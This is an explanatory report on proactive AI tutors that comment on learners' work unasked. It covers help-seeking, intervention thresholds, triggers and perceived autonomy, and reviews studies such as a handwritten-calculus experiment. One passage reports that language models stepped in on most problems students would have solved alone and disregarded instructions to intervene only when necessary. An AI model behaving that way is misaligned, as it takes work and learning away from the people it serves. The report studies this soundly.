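# Adaptive AI tutors that give unrequested feedback: autonomy, transparency, fairness and trust over time

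## Adaptive tutors, unrequested feedback and how learners judge them

An adaptive tutor is software that changes its tasks, hints or feedback according to what it infers about a learner. It keeps those inferences in a learner model, a running estimate of what the learner knows, is doing or needs. Feedback is reactive if the tutor gives it only when the learner asks, and proactive if the tutor gives it unasked. Tutors of both kinds existed long before language models, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, but current models can read ordinary handwriting and free text, which makes it practical to comment on work while a learner is still doing it. This raises the questions of how learners respond to unrequested feedback and whether their opinion of the tutor lasts.

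Suppose an algebra student has to solve 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1. She multiplies out the bracket and writes 5 − 2x − 6 = 1, but the last term should be +6 because −2 times −3 is positive. Her later steps follow correctly from this line, so she gets x = −1 instead of x = 5. A reactive tutor does not respond unless she asks for help. If she asks what to do with −1 − 2x = 1, a tutor that sees only her message will tell her to add 1 to both sides, which is a valid step but doesn't correct the sign error. A proactive tutor that can see her working can send a message soon after she writes −6, perhaps asking her to check the sign of that product. However, she might have caught the error herself by substituting −1 into the original equation, and in that case the message deprived her of some useful practice.

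### From step checking to conversation

Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) reviewed ten years of their tutors for geometry, algebra and the programming language LISP in *Cognitive Tutors*. Early evaluations usually, though not always, showed significant gains in achievement. Each tutor used a model of how students solve the problems, written as production rules (if the goal is X, do Y). Students entered their steps in the program's own interface, so the software could check each step against the rules and respond. Unrequested correction is therefore an old idea. Deep Thought, a logic tutor that university students have used since 2008, shows a pop-up whenever a student misapplies a rule and also has a button for requesting hints.

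Step-based tutors of this sort require students to work in the software's format, while tutors that run on language models accept whatever the learner types. However, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* that older tutors adjusted their help using reliable signals, such as a correct move, whereas a tutor in a chat window has to interpret free text from a learner who may ignore its question. A chat tutor also cannot see the algebra student's page.

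Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, dealt with the second problem by propping a phone camera over ordinary paper. They randomly assigned 117 American adults who had studied calculus to one of three tutors, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One answered typed or dictated questions without seeing the page. Another could see the page when it answered. The third could also look at the page between questions and message the learner without being asked, though its rules made waiting the default. Their example of a message that names an error, "You dropped the negative sign", would suit the algebra student well.

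### Learners who do not ask

To ask for help, a learner has to notice a difficulty, decide that it deserves help and put it into words. The algebra student doesn't get past the first step, because nothing on her page looks wrong to her. One participant who received proactive messages from Kotalwar and colleagues' tutor had also missed an error, on a first problem, and liked that the tutor stepped in. Participants rarely asked any of the three tutors to diagnose an error. Putting the question into words is a separate obstacle, and 23 of the 117 participants described asking as work in itself.

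Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, distinguish help avoidance, where students do not seek help that could benefit them, from help abuse, where students rely on help for problems they could solve alone. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) classifies help-seeking by motive, as instrumental when students want just enough help to get past an obstacle and executive when they want someone else to finish the task. In a 2004 study of an older tutoring system, Aleven and colleagues classed 72% of the student actions they observed as unproductive help-seeking.

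Some learners avoid asking for help even when a tutor is available. In *Should AI Ask First?*, Otmani, Bodonhelyi and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people an AI mentor alongside a 14-minute video on Bayes' theorem. Of those with the reactive version, 31.8% never wrote to it, compared with 8.1% of those whose mentor opened the conversation. Proactive feedback directly addresses avoidance, but it may be the wrong response to help abuse, because some students learn to trigger automatic hints to finish sooner. Maniktala and colleagues limited their unrequested hints to partly worked steps for this reason.

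### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the problem of when to give help and when to let a learner keep struggling. Help saves time and spares frustration, but it can leave learning shallow. Withholding help leaves room for discovery but can lead to wasted effort. Burton and Brown, who worked on computer coaching in the early 1980s, argued strongly for silence, writing that each time the coach tells a student something, it is "robbing him of the opportunity to discover it for himself".

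However, learners do not always accept a tutor that withholds help. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's restrictions once they had the option. In their own experiment, 131 adults used three programming tutors, all reactive. The tutor that only asked questions frustrated them more than one that gave more help when a learner stalled and withdrew it when the learner recovered.

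Two experiments compared proactive hints with hints on request and got opposite results. Razzaq and Heffernan, in *Hints*, studied 72 eighth-grade students, each of whom worked on one algebra topic with a hint button and on another with hints that appeared automatically after every error. Among the 61 who completed both, scores rose by about 14 percentage points with the button and by 4 with the automatic hints. The students who asked for many hints accounted for most of the difference. In Deep Thought, Maniktala and colleagues used past students' data to predict when the next step was likely to be unproductive and showed an unrequested hint only then. On a post-test, students who had received these hints wrote shorter proofs in less time than students who had only the button.

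The rule for when the tutor gives a hint may explain much of this difference. A hint after every error also reaches students who slipped and would have noticed the mistake themselves, while a hint triggered by a prediction is meant for students who are about to struggle. But the students' ages, the subject and the time spent with the tutor also differed, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the rule caused the difference. Maniktala and colleagues also defined the need for help by the length and speed of a solution, then judged success by much the same qualities. The safest conclusion is that "proactive" policies differ enough that one can help students and another can hurt them.

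### What learners judge

Learning gains are one standard for such a policy. Learners apply others, and this is where autonomy, transparency, fairness and trust come in.

Perceived autonomy is a learner's sense of acting by choice and controlling how the work proceeds. The idea comes from Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, in which motivation depends on three basic needs: autonomy, competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). A student can gladly take a hint and still be fully autonomous, but may not be autonomous when working alone because a teacher has banned help. An unrequested correction can support competence at the expense of autonomy, by helping the algebra student reach the right answer while making the solution feel less like her own.

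Transparency concerns what the tutor or school tells learners about where feedback comes from, what data it is based on and why it was given. The algebra student might want to know whether a person or a model wrote the message, whether a camera was watching her page, and why the message came at that moment. *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026), a report from a meeting of 50 researchers, lists the lack of an explanation for why feedback was given among its concerns, because this may affect how learners respond to AI feedback and whether they trust it.

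Perceived fairness is a learner's judgement that the tutor gives help and assessment justly. It is separate from measured differences between groups. A tutor might misread one group's handwriting more often without anyone in a single classroom noticing. A student might also find a tutor unfair even if it treats every group alike, for example because it corrected her neighbour's mistake before a graded exercise but not hers.

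Trust is willingness to depend on the tutor because one expects it to do well, while reliance is acting on its output. They often occur together, but not always. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students who compared explanations from people and from AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but used them less, for fear of looking incompetent. They used the AI despite doubting it because it was always available and nobody would judge them. The study did not involve a proactive tutor, and eight interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they do show that frequent use is poor evidence of trust.

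Calibrated trust matches how reliable the tutor is, but people can trust it too much or too little. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) reviews decades of research on automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output, and on algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. If the tutor wrongly flags a correct sign, a student prone to automation bias will change it and introduce an error, while a student prone to algorithm aversion may ignore the next warning even if it is right.

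### How researchers measure these judgements

Most of what researchers know about these judgements comes from scales on which learners rate their agreement with a statement. Kotalwar and colleagues used seven-point scales, and participants who had received proactive messages gave an average of 5.5 to the statement that the help supported their progress and 2.5 to the statement that it interrupted their work. These ratings are favourable, but the researchers had told these participants beforehand what the tutor could do, and each had received only about five messages.

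The wording of the survey questions also matters a good deal. Kotalwar and colleagues asked whether learners felt in control of which step to try next, and found no significant difference between the three tutors. Otmani and colleagues asked about choice and control, and learners reported more of both with the reactive mentor. The two studies used different tutors as well as different questions, and a learner can feel free to choose the next step while having no say over when the software interrupts.

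Interviews and open questions reveal reasons that a scale doesn't cover, such as the fear of embarrassment that Pal and colleagues heard about. They usually involve few people, and they depend on what those people notice, remember and are willing to admit. Even sincere statements can be a weak guide to behaviour. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning (2026)* compared 112 students' stated plans for using a mathematics chatbot with the requests they then made. Students asked for answers and for conceptual explanations somewhat more often than they had said they would.

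Logs record that behaviour directly. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, found that nine of ten recent computational linguistics papers testing language-model systems with real students relied on satisfaction surveys and self-reported gains. Their analysis of 12,650 messages, from chatbots that students consulted for coursework, found that students often sought answers from tools that teachers had designed for dialogue. In a separate dataset with a satisfaction rating for each response, satisfaction did not correlate with how well the exchange served its teaching purpose. Logs do not record the reason for an action, and sometimes they miss the action itself. Five people in Kotalwar and colleagues' proactive group received messages and never replied. They may have fixed every error on paper or ignored every message, and the chat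 record would look the same.

Tests measure what learners can do, and learners should ideally take them without the tutor, because performance with help can be misleading. Qadir and Mumtaz recount a study in which students with generative AI did better than their peers in practice but 17% worse on exams without it. Tests also have limits. In Kotalwar and colleagues' experiment, the average score rose from 3.3 to 4.6 out of nine, with no detectable difference between the tutors. Because every group both practised and had a tutor, the effect of tutoring can't be separated from that of practice. The sample was also too small to detect a difference between tutors of much less than a point.

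Learners' opinions of a tutor cannot replace test results as a measure of how well it teaches. Meyer and colleagues note a lack of evidence that perceptions of feedback predict actual engagement, better performance or growing competence. Perceptions still deserve study, partly because learners can stop using a tutor they resent, and partly because fair treatment and control over one's own work matter regardless of test scores.

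### Why a first session can mislead

Most experiments that directly compare proactive and reactive tutors measure people only once. Kotalwar and colleagues' participants spent 35 minutes with their tutor, and the researchers describe the result as a first encounter. A single measurement cannot show how responses change, and it may be skewed by the novelty effect, in which people respond differently to a tool while it is new. Curiosity can temporarily raise ratings and effort, for example. Of the 32 people who received proactive messages in that experiment, 11 said they wanted the tutor to take more initiative, but it is unknown whether they would still want this after many sessions.

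A tutor can also be at a disadvantage because it is new. Razzaq and Heffernan's students had used the hint button all year but had the automatic hints for one class period. The researchers suggested that the unfamiliar hints may have confused them, so some of the button's advantage could have come from habit.

Researchers have to question the same learners repeatedly over weeks, without changing the tutor, to separate lasting judgements from first impressions. They also have to track who leaves, because average trust will rise if annoyed students quit, even if nobody has changed their mind. Timing also matters, because a student who welcomes an unrequested hint in a quiet week may feel differently about it the night before an exam. Where the tools in Kobler and colleagues' data were optional, 59% of a semester's use fell in a single exam week.

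## How a tutor decides to speak without being asked

A proactive tutor repeats a cycle throughout a session. It observes the learner's work, estimates the learner's state, decides whether to act, chooses how much help to give and delivers it. Then it waits before considering whether to act again. Designers have to specify each stage, and they need to plan when the tutor stays silent as carefully as the help it gives.

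### Observing the work and estimating the learner's state

What a tutor can observe depends on where the learner works. The logic tutor Deep Thought records each line of a proof and how long it took. The experimental writing assistant in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) receives the text so far, the cursor position and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes. Kotalwar and colleagues' handwriting tutor received about one image of the page per second and analysed every seventh, alongside earlier images and the conversation. In pilot sessions, people set up their phones at different angles and the model misread rotated handwriting, so the researchers added a step that turns the image upright.

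The tutor must then turn this record into an estimate, which is difficult because the same behaviour can have several explanations. Maniktala and colleagues classified each step in Deep Thought by its duration and its efficiency, which they scored using earlier students' solutions. An efficient step counts as productive however long it takes, since a slow student may be planning. A single quick but inefficient step counts as a reasonable guess, and the student doesn't need help. If another quick, inefficient step follows, the student has probably stopped checking whether the guesses lead toward a solution, and the classifier marks that step as needing help.

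The tutor has to estimate whether the algebra student really wrote −6 instead of +6, because the minus sign could be a badly written plus. It also has to estimate whether she will find the error herself. It can be almost certain about the sign and still very uncertain whether she needs help.

### Weighing help against interruption

The usual rule for acting under this kind of uncertainty comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz at Microsoft Research. "Mixed-initiative" means either the person or the software can start an action. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and offered to open the calendar if the probability was high enough.

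There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't. In a tutor, let p be the probability that the learner needs help. Let B be the benefit of helping a learner who needs it, compared with staying silent, and let C be the cost of interrupting a learner who doesn't. Speaking gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its expected advantage over silence is

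pB − (1 − p)C.

This is positive when p is greater than C/(B + C), which is the threshold for speaking.

If B is 3 and C is 2, the threshold is 2/5, or 0.40. If C rises to 6 because the learner is concentrating, the threshold rises to 6/9, or about 0.67. Suppose the tutor estimates a 0.5 chance that the algebra student needs help. A message has an expected value of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 when C is 2, so the tutor should speak, but 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 when C is 6, so it should wait. The tutor might therefore stay silent while she is in the middle of a line and send the same message once she has finished it. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of C to B affects the threshold.

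Horvitz also considered asking the user first. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but a question is also less useful than immediate help when the person needs it. Suppose that asking "Would you like a hint?" has a benefit of 2 for a student who needs help and a harm of 0.5 for one who doesn't, while a hint still has B = 3 and C = 2. The tutor should then stay silent when p is below 0.20, ask when p is between 0.20 and 0.60, and give the hint when p is above 0.60. However, this assumes that students answer accurately, and the algebra student would probably decline because she thinks her line is correct.

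Designers can also choose a threshold without estimating B and C, but any threshold implies a ratio between them. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a system for programming classes in which a language model scores the need to intervene from 0 to 1, based on the student's errors, understanding and history. The system recommends proactive help when the score is above 0.5. If the score were the probability that the student needs help, a threshold of 0.5 would imply that a needless interruption is exactly as bad as a missed chance to help. But a language model's score may not match how often students with that score need help, so the actual ratio could be quite different.

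B is particularly hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the message. Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026), in *DICE*, estimated it by simulation. From the same point in a mathematics dialogue, they generated a simulated student's next response after a given teaching action and after no intervention. A second model scored each response as 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress and 0 for none. The difference between the average scores is the value of intervening, and it was zero or negative for nearly half of the interventions prescribed in their data. They attribute this partly to how people and models label training examples. A labeller who can see the right answer tends to find a reason to step in, while a working tutor must decide from the student's response alone. The simulation measures progress only in the next response, so it leaves out irritation and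 anything the student would have learned by struggling for longer.

Other simulations also suggest that language models speak too readily by default. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed four models a simulated student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and let each model intervene once. The models intervened in 90% of episodes, on average after seeing only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference. When the models could see the whole attempt and whether the answer was right, they intervened in 54% of episodes, but in under 3% of those where the student would have succeeded. So they could recognise when help was unnecessary, but only with information a tutor doesn't have while the student is still working. Fifty people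 who did a similar task with brain teasers intervened less often and later than the models.

### Pauses, task boundaries, errors and forecasts

Most tutors wait for a trigger, an event that makes the software check whether to speak, and then use a rule or a language model to decide. They don't weigh the benefits and drawbacks of speaking at every moment. The main triggers are inactivity, the end of a task or subtask, a visible error, and a prediction that the student will have trouble.

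*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared several triggers for unrequested help in Codellaborator, a programming assistant that ran on GPT-4. Eighteen computer science students used it for short Python projects, and it stepped in unasked 398 times. Students engaged with 53.3% of these interventions and ignored or missed 34.7%, and the researchers counted 12.1% as disruptions. Codellaborator was built to help people write code, so the results are more about when interruptions are welcome than when they teach.

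The inactivity trigger fired after 30 seconds without editing or cursor movement, on the theory that an idle person has attention to spare. Students reported that when they stopped typing, they were usually thinking through a design or a problem. They preferred to try by themselves first and ask for help if that failed. A short pause is even more ambiguous. The writing assistant waits only five seconds by default, although writers can change this and a language model still decides whether to respond.

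Interventions at task boundaries worked better. Students engaged with 73.1% of those that came after they pasted in several lines of code and 66.7% of those that came after they ran the program. They had just finished something and often wanted to know whether it worked. But not every boundary is a good moment. The assistant responded whenever students completed a block of code, often just to acknowledge it and offer more help, and students ignored about half of those messages.

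*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a similar contrast from a five-day field study of software developers. They engaged with 52% of suggestions that appeared when they committed changes (saved finished work to the project's history), but with 31% of those that appeared just after they declined an AI edit. Engagement at commits held steady, which the paper presents as a sign that repetition didn't make the suggestions less useful. But the number of machines in active use fell from 18 to 8, so the steady rate may partly reflect who kept using the tool.

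The size of the task that the tutor lets a learner finish before speaking also matters. If the tutor waits for the algebra student to finish her line, she loses very little. If it waits until she finishes the problem, she will do several more steps with the wrong number, although she may catch the error herself.

A visible error gives the tutor something specific to talk about, and the learner can check the message against the page. But the tutor must read the work correctly, and it may do so less reliably for some learners than for others. An error trigger also doesn't help a learner who is stuck but hasn't written anything wrong. Kotalwar and colleagues added a separate rule for learners who stall halfway, but their tutor always waited if the page was blank, so a learner who couldn't start a problem had to ask for help.

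A forecast trigger, such as Deep Thought's, is meant to prompt an unrequested hint before a student makes an error or stalls. Maniktala and colleagues developed this trigger after an earlier version of the tutor gave frequent unrequested hints at random. Those hints had improved post-test performance among students with low prior knowledge. Among students with high prior knowledge, those who used more hints tended to do slightly worse, though this correlation was not statistically significant. Learners have more difficulty recognising a false alarm from a forecast than a wrong correction, because the predicted difficulty has not happened yet and, after the hint, may never happen.

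### Thresholds and forecasts in pair programming

Two laboratory studies of pair programming, in which two people work on the same code, used a threshold trigger and a forecast trigger with much the same signals. Golrang and Sharma (2026), in *Can providing feedback on gaze and mental-effort synchrony improve pair programming performance?*, call the threshold system reactive and the forecast system proactive. Both are proactive in this report's sense because they gave feedback that nobody had requested.

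The researchers tracked both partners' eyes while the pair looked for bugs. Joint visual attention measured how similarly the partners spread their gaze over the code. Joint mental effort measured how closely their effort, estimated from small changes in pupil size, rose and fell together. The software could show one partner where the other was looking, prompt them to talk, or offer a hint about the bug. Eye tracking also collects data that learners may not want a tutor to have. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what data collection learners will accept.

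The threshold study had 120 pairs, split evenly into four groups. The software gave feedback when a measurement moved more than two standard deviations from a resting baseline. One group received feedback triggered by joint attention, one by joint effort, and one by both, while a control group received none. The combined group fixed the most bugs in the least time, followed by the effort group, the attention group and the control group. But the effort group got only hints, the attention group got the gaze display and the prompts to talk, and the combined group got all three, so the combined group's advantage could come from the wider range of help.

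In the forecast study, 26 pairs worked once with feedback and once without. A machine-learning model predicted the same measurements 30 seconds ahead, and the software acted if the forecast showed the pair leaving the desired state, in which partners look at the same code with similar, moderate effort. Pairs fixed more bugs and finished sooner with the feedback. This system could also switch on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, and that was its most frequent action. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to Copilot's suggestions.

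Golrang and Sharma conclude that the forecast system better preserved learners' agency. They point out that it mostly gave successful pairs the "do nothing" response, and that it no longer gave bug hints, the most disruptive help, mainly to one kind of pair. The threshold system had given high-performing pairs far more of these hints than low-performing pairs. This comparison is weak evidence for forecasting because the studies used different people and different sets of responses, and did not randomly assign participants to the two triggers. The researchers also inferred agency from logs rather than asking participants how much control they felt. No pair in either study used the option to pause or cancel the feedback, which might mean that they liked it, or only that they were taking part in an experiment.

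These studies show that a threshold can be precise without measuring need. Behaviour two standard deviations from a person's baseline is unusual for them, but it isn't always a problem. Partners who look at different parts of the code, for example, may have divided the work sensibly. The researchers describe low joint attention with high joint effort as a productive division of labour, yet their forecast system responds to it by showing each partner where the other is looking.

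### Choosing the depth of help and delivering it

Once the tutor has decided to speak, it has to choose how much to reveal. It could tell the algebra student to check her second line, point to the sign, remind her that two negatives make a positive, or write +6 for her. Each message leaves her less to do than the one before.

The learner model can also guide how much help the tutor gives. Maniktala and colleagues describe a study by Ueno and Miyazawa, who predicted how likely a student using a programming tutor was to succeed with each level of help after a mistake. Students learned most when the tutor chose the level that gave them about a 50% chance of success. With this rule, a stronger student gets a vaguer hint than a weaker student for the same error.

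Uncertainty is another reason for a tutor to reveal less. Horvitz recommended doing less but doing it correctly. For example, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week. A tutor that can't tell whether a student wrote the wrong sign or just wrote it untidily can ask the student to check the line, which does little harm if the line is right.

Instructions about how much help to give don't fully determine what a language model writes. Kotalwar and colleagues told their tutor to name the error, explain why it matters and give one hint without supplying the corrected expression. On average, 86% of the proactive messages a learner received identified an error and 78% pointed to a next action, but 53% also supplied some mathematics directly, such as a formula, a procedure or a worked step. Many messages therefore went beyond pointing out the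 mistake, though this didn't necessarily breach the instructions, since a formula reminder may still leave most of the work to the learner.

How a message is delivered may affect how much it disrupts the learner. The handwriting tutor played a short chime and put its message in the chat, and learners could carry on writing. Pu and colleagues compared two ways of delivering proactive help with coding. In one version, changes and messages appeared without any sign of what the assistant was doing. In the other, the assistant had a visible cursor and a status label, and its conversations were attached to the relevant lines. On a seven-point scale of disruption, students rated the first version 4.6 on average and the second 3.8, compared with 1.6 for an assistant that only answered requests. The difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant, so the visible cursor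 may have helped, but it clearly did not remove the disruption. Students did interpret responses faster in both proactive versions, taking about 19 seconds for each one, compared with 35 seconds for the assistant that waited for requests.

### Waiting after a message

Most proactive tutors apply a cooldown after a message, during which they will not interrupt. This gives the learner time to use the help and keeps one difficult line from producing a stream of alerts. Kotalwar and colleagues set theirs at 45 seconds after any message, whether from the tutor or the learner. If the learner wrote while the tutor was preparing an unrequested message, the tutor discarded its message and answered the learner.

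A cooldown can also adapt to how the student responds. In Pu and colleagues' assistant, each time a student ignored an offer made after a pause, the idle time required before the next such offer grew by 30 seconds. This reduces annoyance for someone who wants to be left alone. In a tutor it would be risky, because students who avoid help also ignore offers of it, so those who most need prompting would get less and less.

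Fixed cooldowns can also delay useful feedback. If the algebra student asks a question and then makes her sign error ten seconds later, a 45-second cooldown prevents the tutor from mentioning it for another 35 seconds. She could finish the problem in that time. The handwriting researchers chose their intervals in pilot sessions, and no experiment has yet shown that 45 seconds is better for learning than 20 or 90.

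### The handwritten-calculus experiment

Kotalwar and colleagues' experiment, published in October 2026, combined all these stages. The 117 adults worked on related-rates problems, which ask how fast one quantity, such as the depth of water in a filling tank, changes when another changes at a known rate. Forty had the text-only tutor, 37 the one that saw the page on request, and 40 the proactive one. Each person took a 12-minute test without AI before and after the 35 minutes with the tutor.

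Each time the proactive tutor analysed the page, it could repair a clear error that affected the solution, help a learner whose valid approach had stalled, or wait, which was the default. It could repair an error after a single analysis. A pause alone was never a sufficient reason to speak, and help with a stall required the same unfinished step to remain on the page for 120 seconds.

Across the 40 learners, the tutor made 5,047 analyses and waited after 96% of them. It decided to intervene 187 times, but the software withheld 20 of those messages because the learner wrote first. Of the 167 messages that reached learners, 157 were repairs and 10 addressed a stall. Eight of the 40 learners received no messages.

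The 96% figure understates how often the tutor spoke, since it could look at the page every seven seconds. Learners in this group attempted about six problems each, so the tutor sent roughly two unrequested messages for every three problems, or one every eight minutes. Teo and colleagues counted whether a model intervened at all during a problem, so their 90% is not comparable with this 4%. Even so, the explicit rules produced a tutor that usually let learners work without interruption.

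Learners rated how far they agreed that they controlled which step to try next on a seven-point scale. Agreement averaged 5.1 with the text-only tutor, 5.9 with the tutor that saw the page on request and 5.7 with the proactive tutor, with no statistically significant differences. Learners who received proactive messages rated them as more supportive than interrupting. On whether feedback accurately reflected the written work, the proactive tutor scored slightly lower than the on-request tutor, which also had a camera (5.5 against 5.9), a statistically significant difference.

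After adjustment for the first test, average scores on the second were 4.7 out of nine for the text-only tutor, 4.2 for the one that saw the page on request and 4.9 for the proactive one. These differences were too small for the experiment to distinguish. Among learners who started with a score of one, the proactive tutor's estimated advantage over the other tutor with a camera was 1.1 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.2 to 2.4. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. They treat it as a hypothesis and estimate that testing it properly would require about 330 people.

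Twelve people in the proactive group said they wanted the tutor to take more initiative, and 11 of them had already received proactive messages, typically about six. This suggests that the messages had not put them off. It's weaker evidence that the messages made them want more, because 32 of the 40 people in the group had received some, so we would expect nine or ten of the 12 to have received them even if the two were unrelated.

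The experiment probably makes proactive feedback look better than it is. One message every eight minutes gives a learner few chances to become annoyed, and the study did not test more frequent messages. Nearly all the messages concerned errors, so the good ratings may not apply to suggestions about what to do next. The participants were adults earning $20 an hour who had studied calculus before, and nothing in their lives depended on the result. A needless interruption therefore did them very little harm, as the intervention rule defines harm. The same message may be much more harmful to a student who is short of time before a graded assignment. That student may also be free to close the program, while a paid participant has a reason to keep it open. The sample also left out 52 people who gave up while setting up the camera.

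The accuracy of the unrequested messages is uncertain too. Three annotators judged about 97% of a sample of 155 of the tutors' mathematical messages to be correct, but only 12 of those messages were unrequested. The researchers did not report how many errors the tutor missed, or how often it waited when a message would have helped, so the 96% describes its restraint and not the quality of its decisions.

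### Timing, focus and depth as separate settings

Comments from participants in Kotalwar and colleagues' study show why a single slider from "less proactive" to "more proactive" would work badly. Twenty of the 117 participants wished the tutor would step in without being asked, 21 wanted more concrete steps, and 16 wanted to work out the steps themselves. One person in the proactive group wanted the tutor to "only point out mistakes unprompted rather than pointing out the next step unprompted". Moving the slider up would give this learner more unprompted next steps as well as more unprompted corrections.

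The researchers propose separate settings for timing, focus and depth. Timing covers when the tutor speaks and how long it waits between messages. Focus is what it speaks about, such as errors, stalls or the next step. Depth is how much of the work it does for the learner. The algebra student could choose immediate error alerts that identify only the line, with full explanations when she asks for them. Another student might want the tutor to wait until the end of a problem and then give a detailed review.

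Pal, Ji and Srihari similarly divide the software into one component that decides whether to intervene and which teaching action to take, and another that writes the message. This lets developers identify which part failed. If a student ignores a hint, it may have come at a bad time, covered something she already knew, or revealed too little to be useful, and each problem needs a different correction. The handwriting experiment varied none of these settings independently, so the case for separating them still rests mainly on what learners said they wanted. Researchers could test it by changing only the delay while keeping the error trigger and wording fixed, then varying focus and depth separately. They could measure the effects with a later test of learning as well as ratings.

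## Who is in control: perceived autonomy

An unrequested message can take up to three decisions away from a student: when to stop and look back at the work, what to do next, and whether the work is right. If the tutor interrupts the algebra student mid-line, she loses control of the timing. If it writes +6 for her, it also takes a step she could have taken herself. Even a message that only says "check that sign" judges the work for her, because it tells her that something is wrong. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, a survey of 330 Chinese students, points out that answers, hints and prompts leave learners different amounts of agency.

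However, a learner who is stuck has little control to lose. Suppose the student puts x = −1 into the original equation and gets 13 instead of 1. She is free to try anything, but she can't find her mistake. A message that points to her second line lets her carry on with a solution that is still mostly her own. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), an experiment on general problem solving, one participant liked that the AI stepped in when they were stuck, and called the help "a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely".

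### Timing: a mentor that speaks during a video

The clearest evidence that proactive help can lower perceived autonomy comes from Otmani and colleagues. They randomly assigned people watching a video on Bayes' theorem to a proactive or a reactive mentor. The proactive mentor sent short prompts at natural breaks, such as the start of a new chapter, with a cooldown between prompts. It adapted them to the learner's pre-test score and behaviour. If someone paused or rewound the video, it later offered specific help.

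Learners exchanged an average of 10.51 messages with the proactive mentor and 2.89 with the reactive one. Conversations with the proactive mentor covered more topics, and learners attempted more answers and accepted more help. Learners with the reactive mentor more often asked isolated questions or requested a summary. Yet the reactive group reported more choice and control over their interactions. Learning gains did not differ significantly between the groups.

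The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. Prompts invite replies, so part of the increase was built into the design. Even when someone answers every prompt, the mentor has chosen the moment and usually the topic. The reactive group's ratings also call for some caution, because nearly a third of that group never wrote to the mentor. These people had complete control over a mentor that stayed silent while they ignored it. That freedom is real, but it doesn't mean they could have used the mentor to get what they needed.

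### Why the calculus learners still felt in control

In the handwritten-calculus experiment by Kotalwar and colleagues, learners reported high control whether or not the tutor gave unrequested feedback. The different survey questions may explain part of the contrast, since a learner told about a dropped minus sign can still choose the next step.

The two systems also sent messages for different reasons. Nearly all the calculus tutor's messages concerned an error on the learner's page, so the learner could see why they were sent. The video mentor sent messages at chapter breaks, even to people who were following the video without difficulty. It probably sent them more often, since the calculus tutor seldom interrupted. A calculus learner could also correct the line with a pen and never reply, while people may feel they have to answer a prompt phrased as a question.

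Another possibility is that people mind interruptions less when they can set the rules for them. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* compared help that people requested by pressing a button to help that arrived on a timer. People in the timer group could set how often the AI stepped in and how many steps it took. Both groups reported similar levels of control. This suggests that learners can feel in charge without starting each exchange, if they can decide in advance when exchanges will happen. But this can't fully explain the calculus result, because those learners knew what their tutor could do but couldn't adjust it.

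Being able to stop the software may also matter. In *AI Instructional Agent Improves Student's Perceived Learner Control and Learning Outcome*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of the same university lecture: a live teacher, a recorded course with a separate chatbot, and an AI lecturer that did most of the talking but that students could pause and question at any time. The AI lecturer used the teacher's slides, script and cloned voice. Among the 125 students in the analysis, perceived control was 0.73 points higher with the AI lecturer than with the live teacher and 0.42 points higher than with the recorded course.

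The students started the exchanges, so this was not proactive feedback. The comparison with the live teacher was also bound to favour the AI, because two of the four survey questions were about setting the pace and allocating one's time, which students in a lecture hall cannot do. The recorded course is a fairer comparison. The AI lecturer's most likely advantage over it is that students could ask a question without leaving the lesson.

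Nobody has varied these features one at a time in a tutor, so it remains uncertain why the results differ. The calculus experiment had only about 40 people per group, so it could also have missed a modest loss of control. The wording of the questions is the easiest explanation to check, because researchers could give both sets to the same learners.

### Steps: a writing agent that sets the order of work

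A proactive tutor can go further and direct the whole task. In *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 79 medical and nursing students and recent graduates to write about 150 words on how a team of nurses had worked, using a bar chart, a communication network and a map of the ward. The study compared two versions of an AI agent that used the same model and information. The reactive agent only answered questions, while the proactive agent asked six questions in a fixed order, commented on each answer, and told the writer when to move to the next chart. Everyone then wrote about a new set of charts without AI.

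The two agents led to very different conversations. Writers using the proactive agent more often connected facts in the charts to general ideas and sound interpretations, while conversations with the reactive agent stayed closer to facts and procedure. But the two groups' later writing scores showed no significant difference. The proactive agent had organised the reasoning during the first task, and there was no detectable sign that writers applied this organisation in the second.

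Jin and colleagues did not report a scale of perceived autonomy, so their evidence on it comes from written comments. One person liked that the proactive agent "asked the right questions on what to focus on". Another found its guidance helpful but "not completely necessary", and would have valued it more if they had needed help. Some people also criticized the reactive agent, including one who found it slower than just studying the charts.

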